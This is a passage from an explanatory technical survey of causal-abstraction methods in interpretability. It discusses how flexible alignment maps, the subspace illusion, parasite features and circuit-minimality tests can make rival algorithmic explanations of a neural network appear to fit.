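- The inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended. Swaps then create only countably many mixed states. Each output has uncountably many hidden states that produce it, because a small enough change to a state leaves the winning output unchanged, so the table never runs out of entries. This holds for text and for digital images. It fails for inputs that can be any real number, although a computer stores even those with finite precision.
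- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- From every layer, each output is reachable, which means that some hidden state makes it the clear winner. A language model can break this rule, because its hidden states have far fewer dimensions than it has tokens to choose from, and some tokens may never come first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that in practice language models can still produce all their tokens. For a yes-or-no task the assumption adds almost nothing, since a network that solves the task already gives both answers.
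- The network has room for the algorithm. It needs at least one unit for each variable, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, and at least one spare unit in every layer. Large models meet this easily, unless the algorithm has more successive steps than the model has layers.
- The network solves the task. Otherwise it would disagree with the algorithm before anyone intervened.

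Of the requirements, the two-unit network most clearly fails the one to keep inputs distinct. Some larger networks fail it too, because ReLU or a narrow layer can map different inputs to the same hidden state. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring numerical rounding, a transformer with random initial weights keeps all its inputs distinct in every layer with probability 1. They also checked the small networks they had trained on hierarchical equality and found no two identical hidden states among those of 1.28 million random inputs. Repeating the check with ten random seeds gave the same result. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) makes the corresponding claim for language models.

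*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are invertible only on restricted inputs, because they contain operations that can merge arbitrary vectors. For an algorithm whose variables sit in several layers, the proof needs slightly more than invertibility on those inputs, because later layers must also keep the artificial states created by earlier swaps distinct. This gap is probably small, since each artificial state has uncountably many candidates and one can usually pick ones that stay distinct.

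The assumptions are therefore reasonable for the networks that people most want to explain. Méloux and colleagues found that four of 56 formulas for XOR fitted one small network when each variable had to occupy a group of neurons. If any map were allowed, all 56 would fit any XOR network that had enough units and layers and kept the four inputs distinct. Any two such networks would share all 56, however differently they worked. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger version of arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that claims about what a physical system computes are trivial.

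### Can anyone find such maps?

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, because building it requires knowing all of the network's hidden states and what the network would do with each one. They therefore also tried to learn maps from data, and scored them on swaps that hadn't been used to learn them.

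They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the hidden state as it is, so each variable has to occupy a group of neurons. The linear map is the one DAS uses. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, or RevNet, which adds a function of one half of the state to the other half, then switches the halves and repeats. Subtracting the same function undoes each addition, so the map is always one-to-one. Adding layers or units makes it more flexible.

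On hierarchical equality, the identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, scores fell substantially in the third hidden layer, which is the last, both for the algorithm that checks both pairs for equality and for the one that checks only the left pair. This drop could suggest that the network holds these variables in its early layers but not in its last. With a ten-layer RevNet, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the scores no longer indicated where the variables were.

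The RevNets also worked on networks that had not learned the task. When a network's weights were random, the algorithm with both equalities reached an IIA of over 80% under the most flexible map in the best of five runs. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached a similar IIA.

A further experiment comes closest to the case of P and Q, because Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network ran. The input consists of three pairs of objects. If X, Y and Z stand for "the first pair match", "the second pair match" and "the third pair match", two algorithms for the task are

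(X AND Y) OR (Y AND Z)

and

Y AND (X OR Z)

Each algorithm has two intermediate variables: the two ANDs in the first, and Y and the OR in the second. Neither set determines the other, so the algorithms are rivals in the same sense as P and Q. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to run the first algorithm. They assigned 12 units in its second layer to each variable and adjusted the weights until swapping those units' values had the effects the algorithm requires. They then froze the network and tested both algorithms on it.

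With identity and linear maps, the first algorithm fitted perfectly at that layer and the second reached an IIA of about 0.75. With a RevNet, the difference almost disappeared. The researchers repeated the experiment with a network trained to run the second algorithm. The first algorithm then reached about 0.65 under the simpler maps, and both reached 1 under the RevNet. So a flexible map can hide a difference that the researchers built into the network, even on data that wasn't used to train the map.

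### Fitting language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also studied indirect object identification, a standard test for language models. A text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. The researchers tested this algorithm on four Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and let the variable take up half of the coordinates in a middle layer.

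Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a RevNet as the map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. It also fitted the two small models that had finished training without learning the task, though less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the hidden states of small models bunch together in a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

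These results seem to conflict with the assumption that the network solves the task. When the base and the source are the same text, the model's own wrong answer remains. Such pairs make up four of the 16 in the XOR example, but they are rare when texts are drawn at random from a large collection. When the texts differ, replacing half of the coordinates nearly always produces an artificial state, and the map can send that state to one for which the model gives the right answer. A high IIA on a large random sample therefore doesn't even show that the network can do the task, unless one also reports how it performs without swaps.

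For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues repeated the search at successive stages of training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave a nearly perfect fit at every stage, including before training began. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only as training advanced. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

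### Where the search fails

On hierarchical equality, no kind of map worked for the algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. Accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance, even with a RevNet, although the theorem implies that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the RevNet had fit its training data but failed to generalize. With 1.28 million training swaps, it reached no more than 55% even on the training data. With only 1,000 swaps, it could memorize them, and its training accuracy exceeded 99%.

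The network kept the information, since no two inputs shared a hidden state, but encoded it in very small differences. In the third layer, the closest two states that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest two that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart, roughly 45 times as far. Among the raw inputs, the corresponding ratio was only about two. A map that recovers the first object has to magnify differences that the network has nearly erased. The failure therefore reveals something about the network, but only because the RevNet was too weak to build the map that exists according to the theorem, and a larger RevNet might have succeeded.

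Geiger, Harding and Icard take the experiments by Sutter and colleagues to show that such maps are strikingly hard to find, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true for the first-object algorithm, but the reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for most of the other algorithms tested.

A failed search is also weak evidence in general, because the search may have stopped too soon. On the smallest untrained Pythia model, the error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps, then suddenly dropped. When Sutter and colleagues tested five separately trained versions of the 410-million-parameter model, they found no good map for one version that had learned the task, which they attributed to poor tuning of the search.

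Changing the names produced a more informative failure. In the main experiment, the training and test data shared no texts but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The map had apparently learned how that model's random weights encoded particular names, which didn't help with new ones. On the trained model, however, the RevNet still fit perfectly, and the linear map fit reasonably well.

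Testing on new names therefore exposed the spurious fit on the untrained model. The same test wouldn't necessarily distinguish between two algorithms on a trained model, because training gives a model regular ways of encoding names, and a map for either algorithm could use those regularities. In the three-pair experiment, the rival algorithm still fitted when tested on new random objects.

### Complexity against accuracy

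Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network uses but encodes non-linearly. But if they allow any map, every algorithm fits, so the test can't rule any out. Between these extremes, accuracy rises as the map becomes more flexible, and the theory of causal abstraction has no rule for how flexible the map should be.

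It is unclear how much one loses by insisting on linear maps. Sutter and colleagues cite work finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Such shapes show that a concept can need more than one dimension, but a linear map can still capture a circle that lies in a flat plane, because a rotation can find that plane. The small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position as an order of magnitude provide a clearer example of a variable that linear maps miss.

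In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's score rose as the model learned the task, while the eight-layer RevNet's score was nearly perfect throughout. This makes the linear map look like the more trustworthy choice. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task itself. *Parasite Features*, a later paper by Sutter and colleagues, reports false fits under linear maps as well.

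Researchers had already met this trade-off with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property of the input, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a network's hidden states. If a probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information. But a layer that keeps all inputs distinct contains everything the inputs determine, so a sufficiently powerful probe can predict any such property, even one the network doesn't use. A simple probe avoids this problem but may miss information that the network encodes in a complicated way.

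Researchers proposed checking how much a probe could memorize, measuring its accuracy and complexity together, or preferring probes with a short description. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these remedies settled the debate. Interventions were meant to avoid the problem by testing how the network uses the information, but an alignment map writes to the hidden state as well as reading from it. Like a powerful probe, a powerful alignment map can compute a variable that the network never computes. It can also compute what the output should be and find a hidden state that produces it.

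Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. A researcher with independent reasons to think that a network encodes the relevant variables linearly can allow only linear maps. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

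## Do linear translations remove the problem?

Unrestricted maps let every algorithm fit because they can send any hidden state to any other, like a lookup table. A linear map can't do this. Each of its coordinates is a weighted sum of the units, and the next layer of the network also computes weighted sums, so it could read such a coordinate in one step. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, use only linear maps because a successful fit is weaker evidence when the map is non-linear. They add that a linear swap has a definite size, which they can compare with the differences between ordinary runs.

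The restriction leaves more freedom than it seems to. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that swapping one coordinate of any invertible linear map changes the hidden state to

$$h^{*} = h^{b} + \langle r,\ h^{s} - h^{b} \rangle\, w$$

where $h^b$ and $h^s$ are the hidden states on the base and the source. The swap measures how far the two states differ along a reading direction $r$, then adds that amount of a writing direction $w$. The map has to satisfy $\langle r, w \rangle = 1$, so that the coordinate ends up with the source's value. Under a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction and have length 1. Under other linear maps, they can differ in both direction and length. The formula holds whether or not the network ever passes information from $r$ to $w$ by itself.

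### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a false fit that a rotation alone can produce. Their example network has one input $x$ and three hidden units, which take the values $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. The unit $h_1$ stores the input but isn't connected to the output. The unit $h_2$ is connected to the output but is 0 on every input, so only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

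A causal model might have one variable, a copy of the input. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, replacing the variable's base value with its source value should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What we swap | Hidden state after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
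| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row uses the diagonal direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The base and source differ by 4 in $h_1$ but have the same $h_2$, and a swap along the diagonal adds half of that difference to each unit. This raises $h_2$ to 2, a value it never takes on an ordinary input, and its output weight of 2 adds the missing 4 to the output. The same happens for every base and source, so the diagonal has an IIA of 1, as $h_3$ does. Yet swapping all of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which includes the diagonal, doesn't change the output.

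The diagonal carries information about the input through $h_1$ and affects the output through $h_2$. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of two such directions works best. If the swap direction is at an angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected one, the swap passes on $\cos\alpha \sin\alpha$ of the difference, at most one half.

They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on the indirect object task. Earlier work had traced how the model does this task. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every component adds its output. Between the two groups of heads is layer 8's MLP, a block of ordinary hidden units that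 appeared to contribute little to the task.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both on new names and new sentence templates. Their main measure was how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the other one. A reduction of 100% eliminates the preference, and a larger reduction reverses it.

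| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction, minus the part the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction, minus the part the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

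The MLP behaves like the first two units of the example network. A direction inside it has an effect that the whole MLP does not, and most of that effect disappears without the part of the direction that the output weights ignore. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so its output weights ignore at least 2,304 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for such directions. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The fit therefore doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

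They acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two subspaces that both carry name position and whose effects cancel. The swap would then disturb one and reveal the other. They consider this less likely because it would apply to nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and strong effects that cancel almost exactly should be rare.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Geiger, who helped develop DAS, also co-authored the conference version of the illusion paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

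Wu and colleagues' reply partly disputes the evidence. The direction in the MLP changed only about 4% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they would count as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the search, they got an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They also point out that the preference measure can reach about 50% while the probability of the correct name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues prefer that measure because several components usually share a signal, so a component can matter even if changing it alone doesn't change the answer. Still, a researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected the MLP.

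Makelov and colleagues also found directions in a larger GPT-2 model that changed the facts it recalled, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was learned from a single pair of facts. Each direction therefore only had to fit a causal model that returns the source prompt's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

Their main objection is that a swap can use ignored directions and still be faithful. Earlier layers determine how hidden states vary, and some of this variation will lie along directions that the next layer ignores. They apply the test from the GPT-2 experiment to $h_3$ in the example network. The output weights ignore any change proportional to $(0, -1, 2)$. Removing that part from $(0, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap along the remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. By this test, $(0, 0,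 1)$ looks like an illusion, even though everyone accepts that direction.

The 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we treat the diagonal the same way, the output rises to 2.6, so the diagonal scores higher than $h_3$ on the test. If we rescale both remainders to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, both give the full 5. Wu and colleagues were wrong to expect rescaling to make $h_3$ look worse, but their conclusion still holds because the test doesn't single out $h_3$ with or without rescaling.

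They also argue that the diagonal may be a second true explanation. If we describe the hidden layer by $d_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$, $d_2 = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $h_3$, the output is

$$\sqrt{2}\,d_1 + \sqrt{2}\,d_2 + h_3 = x - x + x$$

on ordinary inputs. Here the diagonal $d_1$ holds a copy of the input, $d_2$ holds a copy that cancels it, and $h_3$ holds the copy that gets through. This account also predicts what happens if we swap the diagonal and $h_3$ together. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 5) and the output is 9, which is 5 − 1 + 5. No intervention on the hidden layer could refute one description and leave the other standing, because they are the same function in different coordinates.

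Makelov and colleagues accept this for the example network. They think real networks are different because attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, so an explanation should respect the boundaries between them. Wu and colleagues conclude more generally that causal abstraction can establish only that a given set of interventions fails to distinguish two objects, not that the objects have the same structure.

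### Parasite features

The direction in GPT-2 Small's MLP had a low score. The directions that changed recalled facts scored far higher, but Makelov and colleagues had fitted each one to a single pair of facts. In both cases, the argument that the effect was an illusion relied on directions that the network ignores. Sutter and colleagues found strong effects that did not require an ignored direction. They call the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates inputs by some property with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output.

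For example, an English verb agrees with its subject in number but not in gender. Suppose that one coordinate of a language model's hidden state, $g$, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and that the model uses "is" when another coordinate, $n$, is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so $n$ is −1 for both. The model may use $g$ to choose between "he" and "she", but not to choose the verb.

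Now take a linear map that reads along $g$ and writes equally along both coordinates, so $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$ in the order $(g, n)$. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the hidden states are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). They differ by 2 along $g$, so the swap adds (2, 2) to the base. The result is (1, 1), and the model continues with "are". With the base and source exchanged, the result is (−1, −3), and the verb stays singular. From these swaps alone, we would conclude that the subject's gender controls the verb's number.

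A rotation works less well here because it has to read and write along the same direction. It can therefore pass on at most half of the difference, as in the subspace illusion. It moves the base from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which is on the boundary between "is" and "are". If the genders were at −3 and 3, the same rotation would move $n$ from −1 to 2 and produce "are". So a rotation needs inputs that are already far apart, whereas other linear maps can amplify a small difference.

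Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can make such a link whenever three conditions hold.

- **Steering.** Some direction controls the output. Moving the hidden state far enough one way along it gives one answer, and moving it far enough the other way gives the other.
- **Separation.** Some direction has all inputs with the property on one side and all inputs without it on the other, with a gap between them.
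- **Room.** Some amplification is large enough for every swap between the two groups to cross the steering threshold, and small enough for every swap within a group to leave the answer alone.

If the amplification is $k$, the last condition requires

$$2k\,\delta_{\text{disc}} > \varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad k\,\varepsilon_{\text{spread}} < \varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$$

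Along the separating direction, $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$ is the guaranteed gap between the groups, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference within a group. Along the steering direction, $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ is the threshold, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the furthest any ordinary state lies from the centre, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance from an ordinary state to a threshold. So the groups must be compact compared with the gap between them. The two directions can't lie on the same line, but they can be perpendicular, and the network doesn't have to connect them. The proof assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes, since swaps within a group don't change its output.

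A similar theorem for rotations has stricter conditions because rotations can't amplify distances. The separation $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ alone must exceed $\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$, and members of a group must also lie close together along the steering direction.

### Gender and verbs in Pythia, carrying in Llama

The maps in the experiments were much more restricted than general linear maps. They rotated the whole hidden state, applied an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and left the rest unchanged. Each swap then replaced one of those two coordinates.

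Sutter and colleagues first trained such maps on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters that handles both gender and number agreement well. They tested an algorithm that gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, a rule that neither competent speakers nor the model follow. The maps were learned from 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 new pairs. With these maps, swapping gender strongly affected the verb's number in many layers, while plain rotations did much worse.

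This is only a partial fit. When the base and the source both have feminine subjects, the algorithm requires a plural verb, but the model without intervention prefers a singular one. For such pairs, Sutter and colleagues trained the map to leave the model's preference unchanged. The experiment shows that a swap can make gender control the verb, but the model would not match the algorithm on any pair where the base and the source are the same feminine sentence.

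Two-digit addition avoids this problem because Llama 3.1 8B already gets over 99% of the sums right. A plausible hypothesis, taken from a standard interpretability benchmark, is that the model adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and uses a carry variable to record whether the ones add up to more than 9. If the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, then replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Plain rotations couldn't align the carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map could.

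Sutter and colleagues tested whether Llama encodes the carry in a way that rotations miss. They repeated the search at the same layer, but required a change in the carry to alter the answer by some other number $n$ from 1 to 9. Every version was at least 96.6% accurate. A causal model in which the carry contributes 7 can still get every sum right if the rest of the model computes a total that is 7 too low whenever there is a carry. Together with the original, this gives ten causal models that agree on every ordinary sum but disagree about what the carry does, and a suitable map makes each of them fit almost perfectly. This is the most convincing evidence in the paper because it doesn't depend on deciding in advance which directions are unrelated.

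They also plotted how the two learned coordinates affect the output, by moving the hidden states of randomly chosen test prompts to points across the plane and recording how the output changed. For the gender and carry features, the ordinary hidden states lay in a middle region where the output stayed the same. One diagonal separated the two groups of inputs, and the output changed along the perpendicular diagonal. But for subject-verb number agreement, which Pythia does use, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb forms, so a single direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

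Finally, they removed the two coordinates from Llama's hidden state. Accuracy on addition was 99.1% before and 98.8% after. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces instead gave an average of 99.12% over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than for the random subspaces, so the coordinates may contribute a little, but Llama doesn't depend on them to carry. Sutter and colleagues call this strong evidence rather than proof, because other components can sometimes make up for a missing one. Llama could also store a real carry variable non-linearly somewhere else.

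Testing on new vocabulary didn't reveal the problem with these fits. In a further test, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The map made the classification depend on whether the noun concerned entertainment or food. On nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, swaps between the two categories made the intended classification about 37 times more probable relative to the other.

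The more flexible map's advantage over rotations varied between models. On the gender task in Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation shifted the relative odds of the two verb forms by a factor of about 8, and the more flexible map by about 17. In GPT2-Medium, the rotation did just as well, with a factor of about 13 against about 12 for the more flexible map. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the rotation may have found a parasite feature there, but they leave the question open. Restricting maps to rotations reduces the risk of a false fit but doesn't remove it.

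### States the network never reaches

In the example network, the diagonal swap works by setting $h_2$ to 2, a value that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often produce unnatural states like this. They tested DAS and two other common methods. One moves activity along the average difference between two groups of inputs. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activity as a combination of a few features. They compared ordinary hidden states with altered ones by earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the ordinary ones than two sets of ordinary states were from each other, even when the interventions had the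 intended effect on behaviour.

An unnatural state doesn't by itself make a fit false. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence, which stays within directions that don't affect the network's output, from pernicious divergence, which activates pathways that ordinary inputs don't. Even a new state that affects the output can provide good evidence. In the hand-made XOR network from the opening section, swaps produced the hidden state (0, 1), which no input produces, and the resulting output supported algorithm P.

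A large distance between altered and natural states is a reason to check a fit, but a small distance doesn't establish that the fit is genuine. A parasite feature can move a hidden state into a region that the network's states occupy on other inputs. After a gender swap, for example, the state might resemble one for an ordinary plural subject. Sutter and colleagues therefore describe parasite features as a kind of pernicious divergence that may still leave the altered states relatively close to natural ones.

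### False fits and several true ones

A network can pass the tests for two rival models because a map has invented a connection, or because both models describe connections that the network has. The difference shows up in what happens when nobody intervenes. In the gender example, the map in effect splits the verb coordinate into

$$n = g + (n - g)$$

For "man" the two terms are −1 and 0, and for "woman" they are 1 and −2. Gender appears to push the verb towards the plural, but the other term always falls by exactly the amount that gender adds, so the sum is −1 for both words. A swap replaces $g$ but keeps the old value of the other term, which therefore no longer cancels the change in $g$.

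This has the same form as $x - x + x$. Anyone who counts the diagonal in the example network as a real copy of the input would also have to say that gender really affects the verb and something else cancels that effect. Wu and colleagues are right that the algebra allows this. But the same reasoning would also allow a carry that contributes 3 and a carry that contributes 7, so accepting such a description tells us very little about how the network adds. Sutter and colleagues likewise treat this indiscriminate acceptance as a sign that the features are unfaithful.

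P and Q can both fit a network without any such cancellation. In the three-neuron XOR network described earlier, the output depends on $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$. This sum equals *only-A* plus *only-B*, and it also equals *either* plus *not both* minus 1. Each pair of variables accounts for the whole sum, with no leftover term that undoes their effects, so neither fit is false by this standard and P and Q are still rival explanations.

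Rotations don't decide between P and Q here either. If each variable can have its own rotation, swaps give the right output on all 16 base-source pairs for all four variables. For *only-A*, we swap along the direction $(1, 0, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. If the base is 00, with hidden state (0, 0, 0), and the source is 10, with hidden state (1, 0, 0), the swap produces the hidden state (0.5, 0, −0.5). The sum is then 1.5, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the network outputs 1, as Q predicts.

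Cancellation is easy to see in these small examples because the output depends on a simple sum. It is harder to find in a language model, and finding it there doesn't prove that a fit is false, since researchers have observed whole components that partly counteract each other. The two problems can occur separately. As Sutter and colleagues note, an algorithm could have exactly one alignment with a network, and that alignment could still depend on a parasite feature. Removing every parasite feature from the three-neuron network would still leave both P and Q.

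## Can further tests pick out one explanation?

When several explanations pass the same test, a researcher can add another test. The usual proposals are to prefer the smallest explanation, to try new inputs, to intervene on more of the network at once, to check that the omitted parts make no difference, and to look for cases where the rivals predict different results. In 2026, researchers applied most of these in turn to one toy network, which computes XOR with two hidden layers of two neurons each. A positive output counts as 1. They trained the network on slightly noisy inputs, then listed its subcircuits, meaning the possible choices of neurons and connections to keep, and ran each one alone.

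### Preferring the smallest circuit

On the four exact inputs, several choices of neurons gave the right answer every time, and in many pairs of these choices, neither contained the other. Each choice of neurons also worked with several choices of connections. Keeping only the subcircuits with the fewest connections excludes the larger candidates but still leaves a tie, because even with the neurons fixed, two perfect subcircuits had the same number of connections in different places.

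"Smallest" can also mean two things. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish a minimal circuit, which contains no smaller working circuit, from a minimum circuit, which is the smallest working circuit in the whole network. A network can have many minimal circuits of different sizes. Formal criteria don't always capture even minimality. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, examined the criteria proposed with the best-known circuit for the indirect object task. They found circuits that meet the criteria for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, yet contain smaller circuits that also meet all three.

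Finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard. Suppose we want a circuit, no larger than some limit, that gives a network's output on a single input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly as the network grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problems remain hard for shallow networks, and many remain hard even if we accept an approximate answer. The proofs concern the worst case, so a particular network may be easier. Still, when researchers report a sparse circuit in a language model, it is the sparsest one their search found, and a sparser one may exist.

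Some more modest questions are tractable. One is how to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal makes it fail. Such a circuit exists because the full network works and the empty one doesn't, so if we delete neurons one at a time, some deletion must break the behaviour. Putting that neuron back gives us a quasi-minimal circuit. It may still contain useless neurons, and deleting in a different order may produce a different circuit, so we make the search feasible by giving up on a unique answer.

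Researchers could instead train networks to be sparse. However, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found that uniqueness was only weakly related to L1 regularization, which penalizes the total size of the weights, and to orthogonalization, which pushes weight vectors towards being perpendicular. Task complexity was a stronger predictor, but researchers can't choose a more complex task for a network that is already trained.

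### Trying new inputs

The experimenters next compared the toy network's leading subcircuits, numbered 34 and 44, on inputs other than exact zeros and ones. Under small amounts of noise, every subcircuit sometimes disagreed with the full network. Subcircuit 34 matched the network's final 0 or 1 more often, but near the input 00, subcircuit 44 seemed to follow the network's raw output more closely. The ranking therefore depended on which output they compared.

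They then stretched the inputs, for instance from (0, 1) to (0, 10), where the right answer is still 1. This didn't separate the two subcircuits either. When they retrained the network without noise, the scores spread out more, but the two tests favoured different subcircuits. Number 44 now coped better with noise than another subcircuit, number 47, but did worse on the stretched inputs. Some subcircuits even got more answers right under noise than the full network did. Training without noise had fixed the network's behaviour only on the four exact inputs, so agreement on other inputs is weak evidence of how it computes XOR.

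New inputs can still expose a serious mistake, including one that interventions miss. Take a system with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One internal variable, $x_3$, copies $x_1$, and another, $x_4$, copies $x_2$. The output copies $x_3$, so $x_2$ has no effect on it. Suppose we test the system only on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Our causal model is a chain in which a middle variable copies the input and the output copies the middle variable. It describes the system correctly if we align its input with $x_1$ and its middle variable with $x_3$. If we align its input with $x_2$ instead, the model has the wrong input as the cause, but it still passes our tests. It predicts every value on (0, 0) and (1, 1), because $x_2$ equals $x_1$ on both. It also predicts the output when we intervene on the middle variable. Setting $x_3$ to 1 on (0, 0) makes the system output 1, and setting it to 0 on (1, 1) makes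 it output 0.

| Input ($x_1$, $x_2$) | System's output | Prediction of the model that reads $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) would expose the error. Changing $x_2$ alone on one of the original inputs would too, but only because it creates one of these missing inputs.

Adding the condition "only when $x_1 = x_2$" makes the causal model's predictions correct, but it doesn't make $x_2$ the cause of the output, even on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Explanations often hold only for typical inputs, so the condition is not itself a flaw. The model is still inadequate because its purpose was to identify the cause.

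Testing more inputs can't guarantee that we avoid this either. For any finite list of inputs, another system could behave identically on the list and differently on the next input, so any guarantee depends on an assumption about which systems are possible. In practice, new inputs are most useful when we suspect a particular shortcut. For instance, testing with new names exposed the false fit on an untrained language model.

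### Intervening on more of the network

The earlier tests on the toy network used only its inputs and outputs. Next, the experimenters set individual neurons to new values, first choosing neurons that belong to both the subcircuit and the full network. They made the same change in each and compared the effects on the output. With values that the neurons take on ordinary inputs, subcircuit 34 followed the full network slightly more closely than subcircuit 44. With extreme values, most subcircuits passed, probably because the neurons use the tanh activation function, which flattens out at −1 and 1, so large changes all have much the same effect.

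If a subcircuit explains the behaviour, changing neurons outside it should not change the behaviour. Both candidates passed this test when the outside neurons took ordinary values, but every subcircuit failed when they took extreme values, so every candidate had left out neurons that could still change the answer. Subcircuit 34 had the best unweighted average of the four results, but only because of the small difference in the first test.

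All of these interventions changed single neurons. Swapping several variables together is a stricter test, and it exposed the partial placements of algorithm P in an earlier section. Its strictness depends on how many variables we swap. Asiaee (2026) shows this in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Asiaee made simplified versions of the network that kept 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each trial took two images and swapped the values of randomly chosen kept units between them, in both the original and the simplified network. The score is how often the two networks then gave the same answer.

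| How Asiaee simplified the network | Agreement, 10% of units swapped | Agreement, 50% of units swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging units with learned linear formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Removing random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

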